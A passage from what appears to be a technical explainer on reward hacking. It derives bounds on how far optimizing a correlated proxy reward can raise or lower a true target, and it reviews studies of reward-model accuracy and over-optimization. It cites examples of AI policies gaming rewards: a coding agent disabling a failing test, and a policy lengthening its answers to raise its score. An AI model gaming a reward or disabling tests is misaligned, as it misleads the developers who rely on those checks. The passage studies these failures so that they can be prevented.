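| Share of the target's variance from the missing feature | Guaranteed gain |
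|---|---|
| 0% | 1.96 |
| 1% | 1.02 |
| 4% | 0.10 |
| 9% | −0.78 |

If the policy also reaches outcomes that the base distribution never produces, D is infinite and even the smallest missing feature removes the guarantee. The assumption is therefore most believable when experts can list everything that matters. Liu and colleagues found this difficult in a simulated blood glucose control task because they lacked the medical knowledge to choose among the many available health measures. In their traffic and pandemic tasks, the method that relies on known features lost some of its advantage when the target included other features.

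### Errors in a random direction

In the exact worst case, the remainder Z of the target (the part that the proxy does not linearly predict) is directly opposed to the change that the policy makes. Suppose there are N equally common outcomes, and Z is equally likely to point in any direction that the mean, the variance and the correlation allow. These directions form a sphere in N − 2 dimensions. The squared cosines between Z and N − 2 perpendicular directions add up to 1, so the average squared cosine with any one of them is 1/(N − 2). The target gain is then r · a, give or take about

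√(1 − r²) · √((D² − a²)/(N − 2)).

When the policy keeps the top 1% of outcomes and r = 0.9, the remainder can lower the target by as much as 4.18. If the remainder's direction is random, its typical effect is 0.13 with 1,000 outcomes and 0.004 with a million, because the errors of the 10 or 10,000 outcomes kept mostly cancel. If the policy keeps only the single best of 1,000 outcomes, there are no other errors to cancel that outcome's error, and the typical effect is 0.43.

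This is a reasonable model of typing mistakes or careless grading, but a poor model of a learned reward, which tends to make similar errors on similar answers. If a million answers fall into 100 kinds and all answers of one kind share the same error, then N is effectively 100. A policy that produces only one kind of answer gets that kind's full error, however many different answers it writes.

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same target. If ten proxies each have a correlation of 0.7 with it and their errors are uncorrelated, their average has a correlation of 0.95 with the target. Averaging does not remove errors that the proxies share.

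### A stable causal link

Medical researchers often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (2023) describes a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat associated with death from heart disease. The drug won approval, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the true outcome, even though better surrogate values go with better true outcomes.

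A correlation measured in patients who do not take the drug gives no second-moment guarantee, because the base distribution contains no patients who take it, which makes D infinite. Describing patients only by their heart rhythm would make D finite, but the target value of an outcome would no longer be fixed, because the drug can change the risk of death at a given rhythm.

VanderWeele (2013) proposed three questions for judging this danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarizes:

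- Might the treatment harm the true outcome directly, without acting through the surrogate?
- Might the association between surrogate and true outcome come from confounding, such as a common cause?
- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the true outcome?

In the highway example, blocking the ramp directly harms the people waiting there. Bad weather was a common cause in the tasks where no policy had a positive guarantee. A hypothetical drug trial illustrates the less obvious problem of differences between people. Half of the patients have harmless arrhythmias. In the other half, arrhythmias raise the risk of death from 5 to 25 percent.

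| Patients | Arrhythmias without drug | Arrhythmias with drug | Deaths without drug | Deaths with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless arrhythmias | 60% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Dangerous arrhythmias | 20% | 30% | 9% | 11% |
| All | 40% | 25% | 7% | 8% |

Without the drug, 10 percent of patients with arrhythmias die, compared with 5 percent of patients without them. The drug makes arrhythmias much less common overall, but more patients die. Similarly, training could raise a language model's average score on easy prompts while making its answers worse on the prompts where quality matters.

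A stable causal effect of the proxy on the target gives a strong guarantee. Let V = bU + C, where b is that effect and C is all other influences on the target. If the policy leaves the mean of C unchanged, a proxy gain of a raises the target by b · a, at any distance from the base distribution and even for new outcomes. But optimizing only for the proxy score does not ensure that this condition holds. The effect b can also be very different from the correlation r. In standardized units, r equals b plus the covariance of U and C, so if common causes contribute 0.7 of a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 raises the target by only 0.2. Measuring b requires an experiment that deliberately changes the proxy.

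Statistical tests on ordinary trial data can miss such problems. Prentice's criteria, the best known, require that the treatment give no further information about the true outcome once we know the surrogate. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that data can satisfy this condition without a causal relationship, because the underlying model ignores common causes of the surrogate and the true outcome.

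*Informed decision‐making* (2022) describes an alternative by Frangakis and Rubin, who compare what would happen to the same patients under each treatment. One of their requirements, causal necessity, is that the treatment affects the true outcome only if it affects the surrogate. In a trial with parallel groups, researchers see each patient under only one treatment, whereas a developer can run both the reference policy and the optimized policy on the same prompt. If the target falls on prompts where the proxy score stays the same, training has done harm that the proxy does not reflect.

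### A cap on the density ratio

Some knowledge about the errors is useful without any correlation. Suppose the proxy measures the target correctly except that it leaves out a cost K, which is never negative and whose average under P is small. If a policy makes no outcome more than B times as likely as before, then

E_Q(K) = E_P(wK) ≤ B · E_P(K).

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed agents called quantilizers, which have such a cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected reward and takes a random one from the top fraction q. This is top-fraction selection, so the cap is 1/q.

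Suppose a firm's usual trading plans have a hidden cost of $5 a day on average. Among the most profitable 1% of plans, the hidden cost averages at most $500 a day. If these plans earn an average of $10,000 a day, they are worth at least $9,500 a day on average after the hidden cost. For the top 0.01%, the limit on the average hidden cost is $50,000 a day, which could easily exceed the profit.

This cap depends only on the mean cost, and for rare disasters it is much tighter than the mean-shift inequality. If the $5 comes from a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million, the standard deviation is $5,000, and the mean-shift inequality allows a hidden cost of almost $50,000 a day for the top hundredth, while the cap allows $500. For a steady cost, the mean-shift inequality is tighter. If the cost averages $5 with a standard deviation of $1, it allows at most about $15, while the cap still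 allows $500. For top-fraction selection, the cap is tighter whenever the cost's standard deviation is more than D times its mean.

A cap of B also limits the distance D to √(B − 1), but a limit on D does not imply a cap. As an earlier example showed, a policy with D = 10 can make an outcome a million times as common if the outcome is rare enough.

Among policies with a cap of 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest mean proxy score, because it gives the highest-scoring outcomes the largest allowed ratio until their shares add up to 1. When the variance and correlation were known, the cut-off linear policy was best, so the best policy depends on what the developer knows about the errors. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to decisions with many steps.

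The argument for a small average cost is that people notice their own frequent mistakes. According to *When to use quantilization*, a teacher writing a reward function may forget some failures, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The hidden failures should then be rare under a base distribution of human behaviour. For the average cost to be small, they must also be limited in size. If the one-in-a-million crash costs $1 trillion instead of $5 million, the average hidden cost is $1 million a day, and even keeping the top half of the firm's plans could double it.

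## Does the guarantee carry over to tasks with many steps?

The guarantee carries over if D measures the difference in how often two policies reach each situation. Comparing only their action probabilities in each situation is not enough, because small differences in those probabilities can add up over many steps.

### Returns as averages over time

Suppose an agent acts at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a reward at step t has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The policy's return is

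(1 − γ) · E(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …).

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so we can imagine stopping each run at a random step, with probability (1 − γ)γ^t for step t, and recording the state and action at that step. The occupancy measure is the distribution of these records, and the return is the mean reward under it.

Let P and Q be the occupancy measures of the reference policy and the optimized policy. The earlier proofs only used the identity E_Q(X) = E_P(wX), which still holds, so the exact worst case is still

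r · a − √(1 − r²) · √(D² − a²),

however many steps the task has. The variances and the correlation now describe single moments, not whole runs. The policy also has less freedom than before, because it must pass through some states to reach others. This can lower the largest guaranteed gain, but it doesn't affect the guarantee for a given policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues note that if both rewards depend only on the state, we can leave actions out of the occupancy measure. D is then the same or smaller, because merging outcomes never increases the chi-squared divergence.

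### A small change in one probability

Occupancy is hard to measure, so developers usually penalize differences in action probabilities, averaged over the states that the optimized policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Theorem A.5 that such a penalty cannot guarantee an improvement in the target. For any f-divergence (such as KL or chi-squared), any penalty that increases with it, and any correlation r between 0 and 1, there is a task in which some policy raises the proxy by more than the penalty but lowers the target.

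Their proof uses four states. The table gives the states names from the highway example and sets r = 0.4 and γ = 0.99.

| State | Proxy | Target | Base share of time | Optimized share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | +1 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Congestion | −1 | −1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Ramp open | −1 | +1 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Ramp blocked | +1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Each run starts in one of the four states. The policy has a real choice only while the ramp is open, when it can block the ramp or leave it open at each step. A blocked ramp stays blocked. The reference policy blocks the ramp with probability 1 percent per step, and the optimized policy with probability 2 percent. The doubled rate moves a third of the "ramp open" time to "ramp blocked", which raises the proxy by 0.10 and lowers the target by 0.10.

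The action probabilities hardly differ. Their KL divergence is 0.0039 nats while the ramp is open and zero otherwise, so the average is about 0.0004. A penalty of 200 times this average would be only 0.08, which is less than the proxy gain. A stronger penalty also fails if the task is longer. With γ = 0.9999 and blocking probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 percent, the average divergence is 100 times smaller, but the shares of time are almost the same as in the table.

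The problem does show up in the occupancy measures. Here D is 0.18, and the exact worst case is −0.10, equal to the actual change in the target. So the target in this example is the worst one that the second moments allow.

In the theorem, the task is chosen after the penalty is fixed. A developer who knows the discount factor γ can do better by summing the discounted KL divergences over the steps instead of averaging them. This sum is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, because the last step of a randomly stopped run contains no more information about the policy than the whole run. In the example, the sum is 0.039 nats and the occupancy divergence is 0.017 nats. But a bound on KL divergence guarantees little unless the errors have light tails, as an earlier section showed.

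### Single responses from a language model

For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two kinds of divergence are equal. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for every f-divergence in Lemma A.6, treating the whole answer as one action. Both policies receive the same mix of prompts, so the prompt's probability cancels in the density ratio, leaving only the ratio of the answer's probabilities.

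In Lemma A.7, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt and the text so far. The lemma shows that the discounted sum of the per-token KL divergences equals the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. It assumes that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, and that only one sequence of actions leads to each state. The text so far therefore determines every earlier choice, and its log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The lemma covers only the KL divergence because the argument depends on the logarithm turning a product into a sum.

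As an earlier section showed, the total KL divergence can be large even when the average per token is small. Training can also concentrate that total in a few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. A per-token KL penalty then favours changing only the few tokens that state the final answer. For example, raising the probability of one answer token from 30 to 99 percent adds about 1.1 nats. Averaged over a text of 1,000 tokens, that is only 0.0011 nats per token, although the model now gives the same answer nearly every time.

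### Agents that use tools

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of divergence to differ once developers train agents that use tools or hold long conversations. A tool can respond unpredictably, and an agent can reach the same situation, such as a deleted file, in many ways.

Unpredictable responses alone do not cause a difference if the state includes the whole transcript. A tool responds to a given request with the same probabilities under both policies, so these probabilities cancel in w. The difference arises when rewards depend on the current situation and not on how the agent reached it. For an example similar to the blocked ramp, suppose a coding agent disables a failing test with probability 1 percent per turn before training and 2 percent after. Over 50 turns, the chance of this happening rises from 39 to 64 percent, while the average KL divergence is only about 0.0025 nats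 per turn.

Per-token limits on KL divergence also become loose over long tasks. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the KL divergence of a turn is at most the per-token limit times the largest number of tokens in a turn. With a limit of 0.001 nats and turns of up to 500 tokens, this allows up to 0.5 nats per turn and 10 nats over 20 turns. Exponential weighting lost its guarantee at 1.4 nats for r = 0.9.

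### The cost of judging whole sequences

We could avoid occupancy measures by treating a whole run as one outcome, but D then grows very quickly with length. Suppose the steps are independent and the policy has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 at each. The density ratio of a sequence is the product of the ratios at its steps, and the mean square of a product of independent factors is the product of their mean squares. For n steps,

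D² = 1.01ⁿ − 1.

The KL divergence only adds up. For small changes it is about half the chi-squared divergence, or 0.005 nats per step.

| Steps | KL (nats) | Distance D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 145 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 4 × 10²¹ |

*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) provides evidence that real density ratios spread out in a similar way. It compares a language model during training with the earlier version that generated its training texts. The log-ratio of a whole text was roughly normal, with a standard deviation that grew like the square root of the text's length. If log w is normal with variance s² under P, then D² is e^(s²) − 1, so D grows exponentially with length when the variance grows in proportion to length.

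Some training methods avoid such extreme ratios by using a different ratio. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) explains that GSPO, a method that scores whole responses, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios. A 1,000-token response that has become 1,000 times as likely then has a ratio of only 1.007. This makes training more stable, but the geometric mean is not the response's density ratio, so a D computed from it gives no guarantee.

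### When averaging over steps helps

Now suppose each of the 1,000 steps is a separate decision, such as when to let one car merge, with its own proxy and target reward. Rewards at different steps are independent, and the proxy and target at each step have correlation r = 0.9. The policy's density ratio at each step is linear in that step's proxy.

| What counts as an outcome | Proxy gain a | Distance D | Exact worst case |
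|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| The whole sequence | 3.16 | 145 | −60 |

Each row gives the gain in standard deviations of that row's outcome. The guaranteed 0.09 per decision adds up to 90 over the sequence, and the standard deviation of the total is √1,000, or 31.6, so the gain is 2.85 standard deviations. The policy is the same in both rows. In the first row, the total is a sum of rewards for single decisions. The second row also includes targets that depend on rare combinations of decisions, such as a disaster that occurs only after one particular sequence.

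Averaging over steps works only if the reward at each step depends on just the current state and action, and the state doesn't record too much of the past. If every state-action pair has a share of at least p under the reference policy, D cannot exceed √(1/p − 1), however long the task is. In the four-state example, this limit is 2.4.

Averaging helps much less with text, because each state contains everything written so far. In the 1,000-token example, averaging over all positions lowers D only from 145 to 46. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) compares an older model, which produced the training data, with the current one, and proves that the chi-squared divergence between their distributions of partial texts can be arbitrarily large. For example, if some partial texts make up a tenth of the old data and the current model produces them a thousandth as often, the divergence is at least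 about 100.

The reward also often comes only at the end. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training on human feedback usually applies the reward model's score at the end of an answer and spreads the KL penalty over the tokens. Averaging over positions then has no advantage, because all the reward is at the last position, where the density ratio is that of the whole answer. The other 999 positions add to D but carry no reward.

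### Policies that a penalty can separate

A valid bound may still fail to rank a useful policy above a harmful one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in four gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In each, the researchers compared a safe starting policy, a policy that was trained on the observed reward and exploits its flaws, and a policy trained on the true reward. They checked whether subtracting any multiple of the occupancy divergence from the observed reward would rank the policy trained on the true reward first.

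With the KL divergence, no multiple worked in any of ten training runs in two of the gridworlds. In the other two, the number of runs in which some multiple worked depended on how randomness was added to the policies. It was zero or four out of ten in one gridworld, and ten or five out of ten in the other.

When the harmful policy has the higher observed reward, a suitable multiple exists only if the useful policy gains more observed reward per unit of divergence than the harmful one does. With D as the divergence, this gain per unit is a/D, which also determines whether the guarantee is positive. No such penalty works against a harmful policy that gains a lot of observed reward while staying close to the reference policy.

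### Estimating D

For single responses, a developer can compute w from the two models' probabilities. Liu and colleagues estimate D² by averaging w + 1/w − 2, which is never negative, over the optimized model's answers. They take this formula from Laidlaw and colleagues. The mean of w under Q is 1 + D², and the mean of 1/w under Q is 1 if the two models can produce the same answers, so the formula gives D² on average.

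The estimate is unreliable for long answers. If log w is normal and D is 145, about half of D² comes from one answer in 1,200, so a sample of 100 will usually give a value far too low. The KL divergence is much easier to estimate. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that the sum of the per-token divergences along one sampled text is close to the total KL divergence if the text is long enough.

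In tasks such as traffic control, nobody can compute the shares of time directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a neural network that guesses which policy produced a given state and action. Its output d minimizes

E_Q(log(1 + e^(−d))) + E_P(log(1 + e^d)).

Setting the derivative to zero at a single outcome gives e^d = Q/P, so the discriminator's ideal output is log w. The average of e^d − 1 over the optimized policy's outcomes then estimates D². The algorithm alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy. At each step it subtracts a penalty proportional to w/D from the proxy reward, so the penalty is largest where the policy has departed furthest from the reference policy.

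A discriminator that always outputs 0 has a loss of 2 · log 2, or about 1.39, and estimates D = 0 for every policy. Liu and colleagues found that the loss stayed near 1.4 in the traffic task with the original code, which updated the discriminator only a few times per round. With 200 passes through the data per round, the loss fell below 0.2. If the loss were that low on fresh samples, D would be at least 2.4. But a network can also reach a low loss by memorizing its training samples, which makes the policies look further apart than they are.

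Their Theorem 2 bounds the discriminator's error. With n independent samples from each policy, the average absolute error in w under P is, with high probability, at most

C · (γ′ + √(log(M/δ)/n))^(1/2),

where δ is the probability that the bound fails, M and γ′ describe how well a finite set of M functions approximates all the ratios the network can represent, and C is a constant. If γ′ is negligible, the error falls like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

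The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true ratio and that all ratios lie between two positive constants, α and β. Successive steps of one run are not independent, so n is effectively smaller than the number of recorded steps. The theorem also bounds the error in w, but D depends on w², so if β is 10,000, an average error of 0.001 in w can change D² by as much as 20.

### States that the reference policy never visits

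The upper limit β excludes the most dangerous case, in which the optimized policy reaches states that the reference policy never visits. The ideal discriminator output for those states is infinite, but samples cannot show whether a state is impossible under the reference policy or only rare. Suppose one state accounts for one in a million of the reference policy's visits and another for one in a billion. A batch of 40,000 reference samples, the size used for traffic, would miss the first state 96 percent of the time and the second almost always. Yet if the optimized policy visits both equally often, the second adds about 1,000 times as much to D².

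To evaluate policies in continuous tasks, Liu and colleagues count a state-action pair as unvisited if the discriminator's output diverges. They leave such pairs out of the worst-case score and separately report the share of time a policy spends on them. Training the discriminator longer reduced this share. In the pandemic and blood glucose tasks they found no such pairs for any policy, but they acknowledge that the discriminator may have missed them.

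For a gridworld, they instead assign unvisited state-action pairs a minimum feasible reward. This restores a finite guarantee, but the minimum has to come from knowledge of the task because the measured correlation doesn't provide it. If the policy spends 0.1 percent of its time in new states, and the target there is never more than 20 standard deviations below its reference mean, these states lower the average target by at most 0.02 standard deviations. The earlier bound then applies to the other 99.9 percent of the time.

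## How well can the agreement be measured?

Every bound so far takes the correlation r and the variances as known. In practice, a developer estimates them from a sample of outcomes with target labels. Sampling error is usually the smallest problem with these estimates. The larger ones are that the sample can miss rare outcomes that matter a lot, the labels can be wrong, and the outcomes often come from a different distribution than the reference policy's.

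### Outcomes that the sample misses

Suppose a developer labels 10,000 outcomes from the reference policy and finds a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and target. The policy also produces one outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Its proxy score is average, but its target value is 1,000 measured standard deviations below the mean. The sample has a 90 percent chance of missing it. But this outcome accounts for 91 percent of the target's true variance and lowers the true correlation to 0.27.

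Suppose optimization makes this outcome 100 times as common, the density ratio is otherwise linear in the proxy, and the proxy rises by 0.5. The distance D is then about 0.59. With the measured correlation, the exact worst-case formula guarantees that the target rises by at least 0.31, but it falls by 0.54. With the true correlation and variance, the formula gives a worst case of −0.55, so the error comes from the measured inputs.

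A better estimate cannot solve this without an assumption about tails. A procedure that computes an upper limit on the target's variance from n labels, and is correct 95 percent of the time for every distribution, would have to return an infinite limit in at least 95 percent of samples. This is because adding an outcome with probability far below 1/n almost never changes the sample but can make the true variance arbitrarily large. For the same reason, a lower limit on r with the same guarantee could almost never be above zero.

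The correlation can be measured much better when we know how bad outcomes can get. If a particular kind of outcome never appears among n labels, it makes up less than 3/n of all outcomes, with 95 percent confidence. Suppose every target value is within 20 measured standard deviations of the mean. With 10,000 labels, an unseen kind of outcome can then add at most 0.12 to a measured variance of 1. If its proxy score is average, it can lower r from 0.90 to about 0.85 at worst.

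### Sampling error near r = 1

If proxy and target are jointly normal, the standard error of a measured correlation r is about (1 − r²)/√n. With n = 1,000 labels, this is 0.006 at r = 0.9 and 0.0006 at r = 0.99. Heavier tails increase the standard error. It is 1.7 times as large for a joint t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, and with four or fewer the formula fails because the fourth moments are infinite.

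The bounds depend on √(1 − r²), which changes quickly near r = 1. It is 0.14 at r = 0.99 and 0.20 at r = 0.98. For a policy that keeps the top 1 percent by a normally distributed proxy, this difference in r lowers the guaranteed gain from 1.29 to 0.70. Random error rarely has so large an effect, because the relative standard error of √(1 − r²) is only r/√n, or about 3 percent with 1,000 labels. But a systematic error of 0.01 in r does not shrink as the sample grows.

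### Errors in the labels

Labels usually contain noise. If the noise is independent of both proxy and target, it leaves their covariance unchanged but increases the spread of the labels, which lowers the correlation. Statisticians call this attenuation. The reliability of the labels is the share of their variance that comes from the target, and

measured r = true r × √reliability.

If the target is measured with a reliability of 0.64, a perfect proxy has a measured correlation of 0.8. Selecting the top tenth by a normally distributed proxy would then raise the target's mean by 1.75 standard deviations, but the worst case calculated from a correlation of 0.8 is a fall of 0.06 standard deviations. This error is safe because underestimating the correlation only weakens the guarantee.

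A developer can correct for attenuation by having two people label the same outcomes. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their labels equals the reliability, and dividing the measured r by the square root of the reliability gives the true r.

Independence is a strong assumption for learned rewards. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval is used both to train and to evaluate a reward model, so failures in training and evaluation are correlated. Suppose raters favour confident answers, this bias makes up 36 percent of the variance in their labels, and the reward model reproduces those labels perfectly. The measured correlation is then 1, but the correlation with the target is 0.8. The measurement overstates the agreement, which is the dangerous direction, and a second rater with the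 same bias would not reveal the error.

### Correlation among selected outcomes

As noted earlier, a narrower range of proxy scores lowers the correlation by itself. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose the target rises linearly with the proxy and the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. If selection multiplies the standard deviation of the proxy by k, the correlation becomes

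rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²).

With r = 0.9 and k = 0.3, the correlation is 0.53. The target still rises by 0.9 of its original standard deviation for each original standard deviation of the proxy, so optimization works as well as before.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe reward hacking as a correlation that "breaks down under optimization", although their formal definition depends on the target's mean. A lower correlation after optimization is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, because selecting on the proxy restricts its range, which can lower the correlation. The slope is more informative, because selection on the proxy alone leaves a linear slope unchanged. In the highway example from the first section, the correlation went from 0.40 to −0.56, and range restriction cannot reverse the sign of a linear relationship.

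The formula also works in the other direction. If the standard deviation of proxy scores is twice as large on a test set as under the reference policy, a correlation of 0.70 under the reference policy becomes 0.89 on the test set. A developer who uses 0.89 in the bounds will overstate the guarantee.

### Pairwise accuracy

Developers seldom report a correlation for a reward model. They usually report pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model scores the better of two answers higher. If proxy and target are jointly normal,

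accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula follows from picturing quantities as arrows, where B is the angle between the proxy and the target and cos B = r. After rescaling, the difference between two random outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane of the two arrows. The proxy and the target rank the two outcomes in opposite orders only if this direction falls in one of two wedges, each of angle B. The probability of that is 2B/360, with B in degrees.

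An accuracy of 75 percent therefore means r = 0.71, and 90 percent means r = 0.95. The last column of the table repeats the largest gain that any policy can guarantee with a normal proxy.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation r | Largest guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 86% | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 1.62 |

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models with 16,038 human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. One of the best, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6 percent of the votes, which corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.5. Part of the disagreement is noise in the votes, so the correlation with what people value on average is probably higher.

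Without normality, accuracy does not determine r:

- **High accuracy, low correlation.** Suppose proxy and target are identical except for one outcome in 1,000, which has an average proxy score and a target value of −100. The accuracy is 99.9 percent, but r is 0.30.
- **Low accuracy, high correlation.** Suppose proxy and target are both about −9.5 in a disaster that makes up 1 percent of outcomes, and are otherwise unrelated. Then r is 0.90, but the accuracy is only 51 percent.

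Accuracy has one advantage over a correlation across all prompts. Most benchmarks compare answers to the same prompt, so the result can't be inflated by differences between easy and hard prompts, which the policy doesn't control.

### Does accuracy predict the result of optimization?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served as the target for the other nine, giving 90 proxy-target pairs. For each pair, they divided the target gain from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the target directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran without a KL penalty.

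They also derived the relation between accuracy and r under normality as an integral, which they evaluated numerically. The integral equals the arcsine formula above. Their best-of-n results included clear outliers from the predicted curve. For some targets, the true score hardly declined as optimization increased, while for others it declined with nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracy.

Accuracy can mislead partly because it does not determine how fast a policy trains. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an answer more likely according to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the likely answers, training barely moves the policy, however accurate the ranking. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the inverse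 cube root of the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores under the starting policy. The bounds on correlated proxies do not contain reward variance because they standardize the proxy. Reward variance affects how far a given amount of training moves the policy, but not what the correlation guarantees after the move.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models as proxies for Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A larger reward model served as the target. They made a sixth proxy by compressing the target's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the six proxies.

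| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Compressed target | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

After one pass through the data, the gain in the target correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. Training on the compressed target, which ranks answers perfectly, raised the target more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but to raise the target slowly. Assuming normality, the 95 percent interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.98.

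The second row also shows why the choice of test data matters. By the arcsine formula, the same reward model has a correlation of 0.73 with the target on UltraFeedback but only 0.27 on the policy's own answers, which is the correlation to use in the bounds.

Larger and newer studies give mixed results. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) asked reward models to pick the one correct answer out of four for most of their 1,865 prompts. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models. Models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to similar results, but some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

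Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose training pairs for DPO and collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting language models. Accuracy on human preferences best predicted the results of the votes, with a correlation of 0.77, but scores on the original RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with them. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95.

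*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out reasons before choosing an answer. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On one benchmark, 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. Across a small set of reward models, a score that required both the right choice and the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the final results.

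Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They propose ignoring a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, because training then rarely makes that answer more common. The adjusted measure usually predicted the true gain better, but its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Some errors can help training. If a mediocre answer starts out much more likely than the best one, training on the true reward can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A proxy that underrates the mediocre answer avoids this delay.

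| Study | Reward models | Optimization method | Correlation of accuracy with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Policy gradient | −0.28 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Lai and colleagues | Several | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
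| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Policy gradient | Below 0.4 |

Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning, both in the table and in the two studies that tested both methods. The bounds would suggest this, because best-of-16 only chooses among the reference policy's own answers and has a distance D of 2.69, while a trained policy can move much further from the reference policy and exploit errors that the test pairs do not contain. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. Answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

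### Measuring again as the policy moves

A developer can collect new labels on the optimized policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this four times in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the target. Each round added labels for answers to 1,000 prompts.

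In the first round, the true score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, but in the fourth round it stayed positive beyond that point. The gap between proxy and true scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimization remained. In every round, the mismatch between the two score distributions grew again once the policy had moved far enough from the labeled answers.

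Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones. Restarting each round from the original policy also worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization, even with a better reward model.

Pooling also helps with the bounds. If a sample mixes the outputs of m policies in equal parts, none of them produces any outcome more than m times as often as the mixture does. Each policy's distance D from the mixture is therefore at most √(m − 1), which is 1 for two policies. D stays finite even if one policy produces outcomes that another never does.

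But by then the developer has labels for the new policy's own outputs and can average them to estimate its mean target value, without using a correlation. With 400 accurate labels, the standard error of that mean is 0.05 of the target's standard deviation under that policy. A sample of this size can still miss very rare disasters. A correlation measured on the pooled labels is more useful for the next policy, whose outputs nobody has labelled yet.
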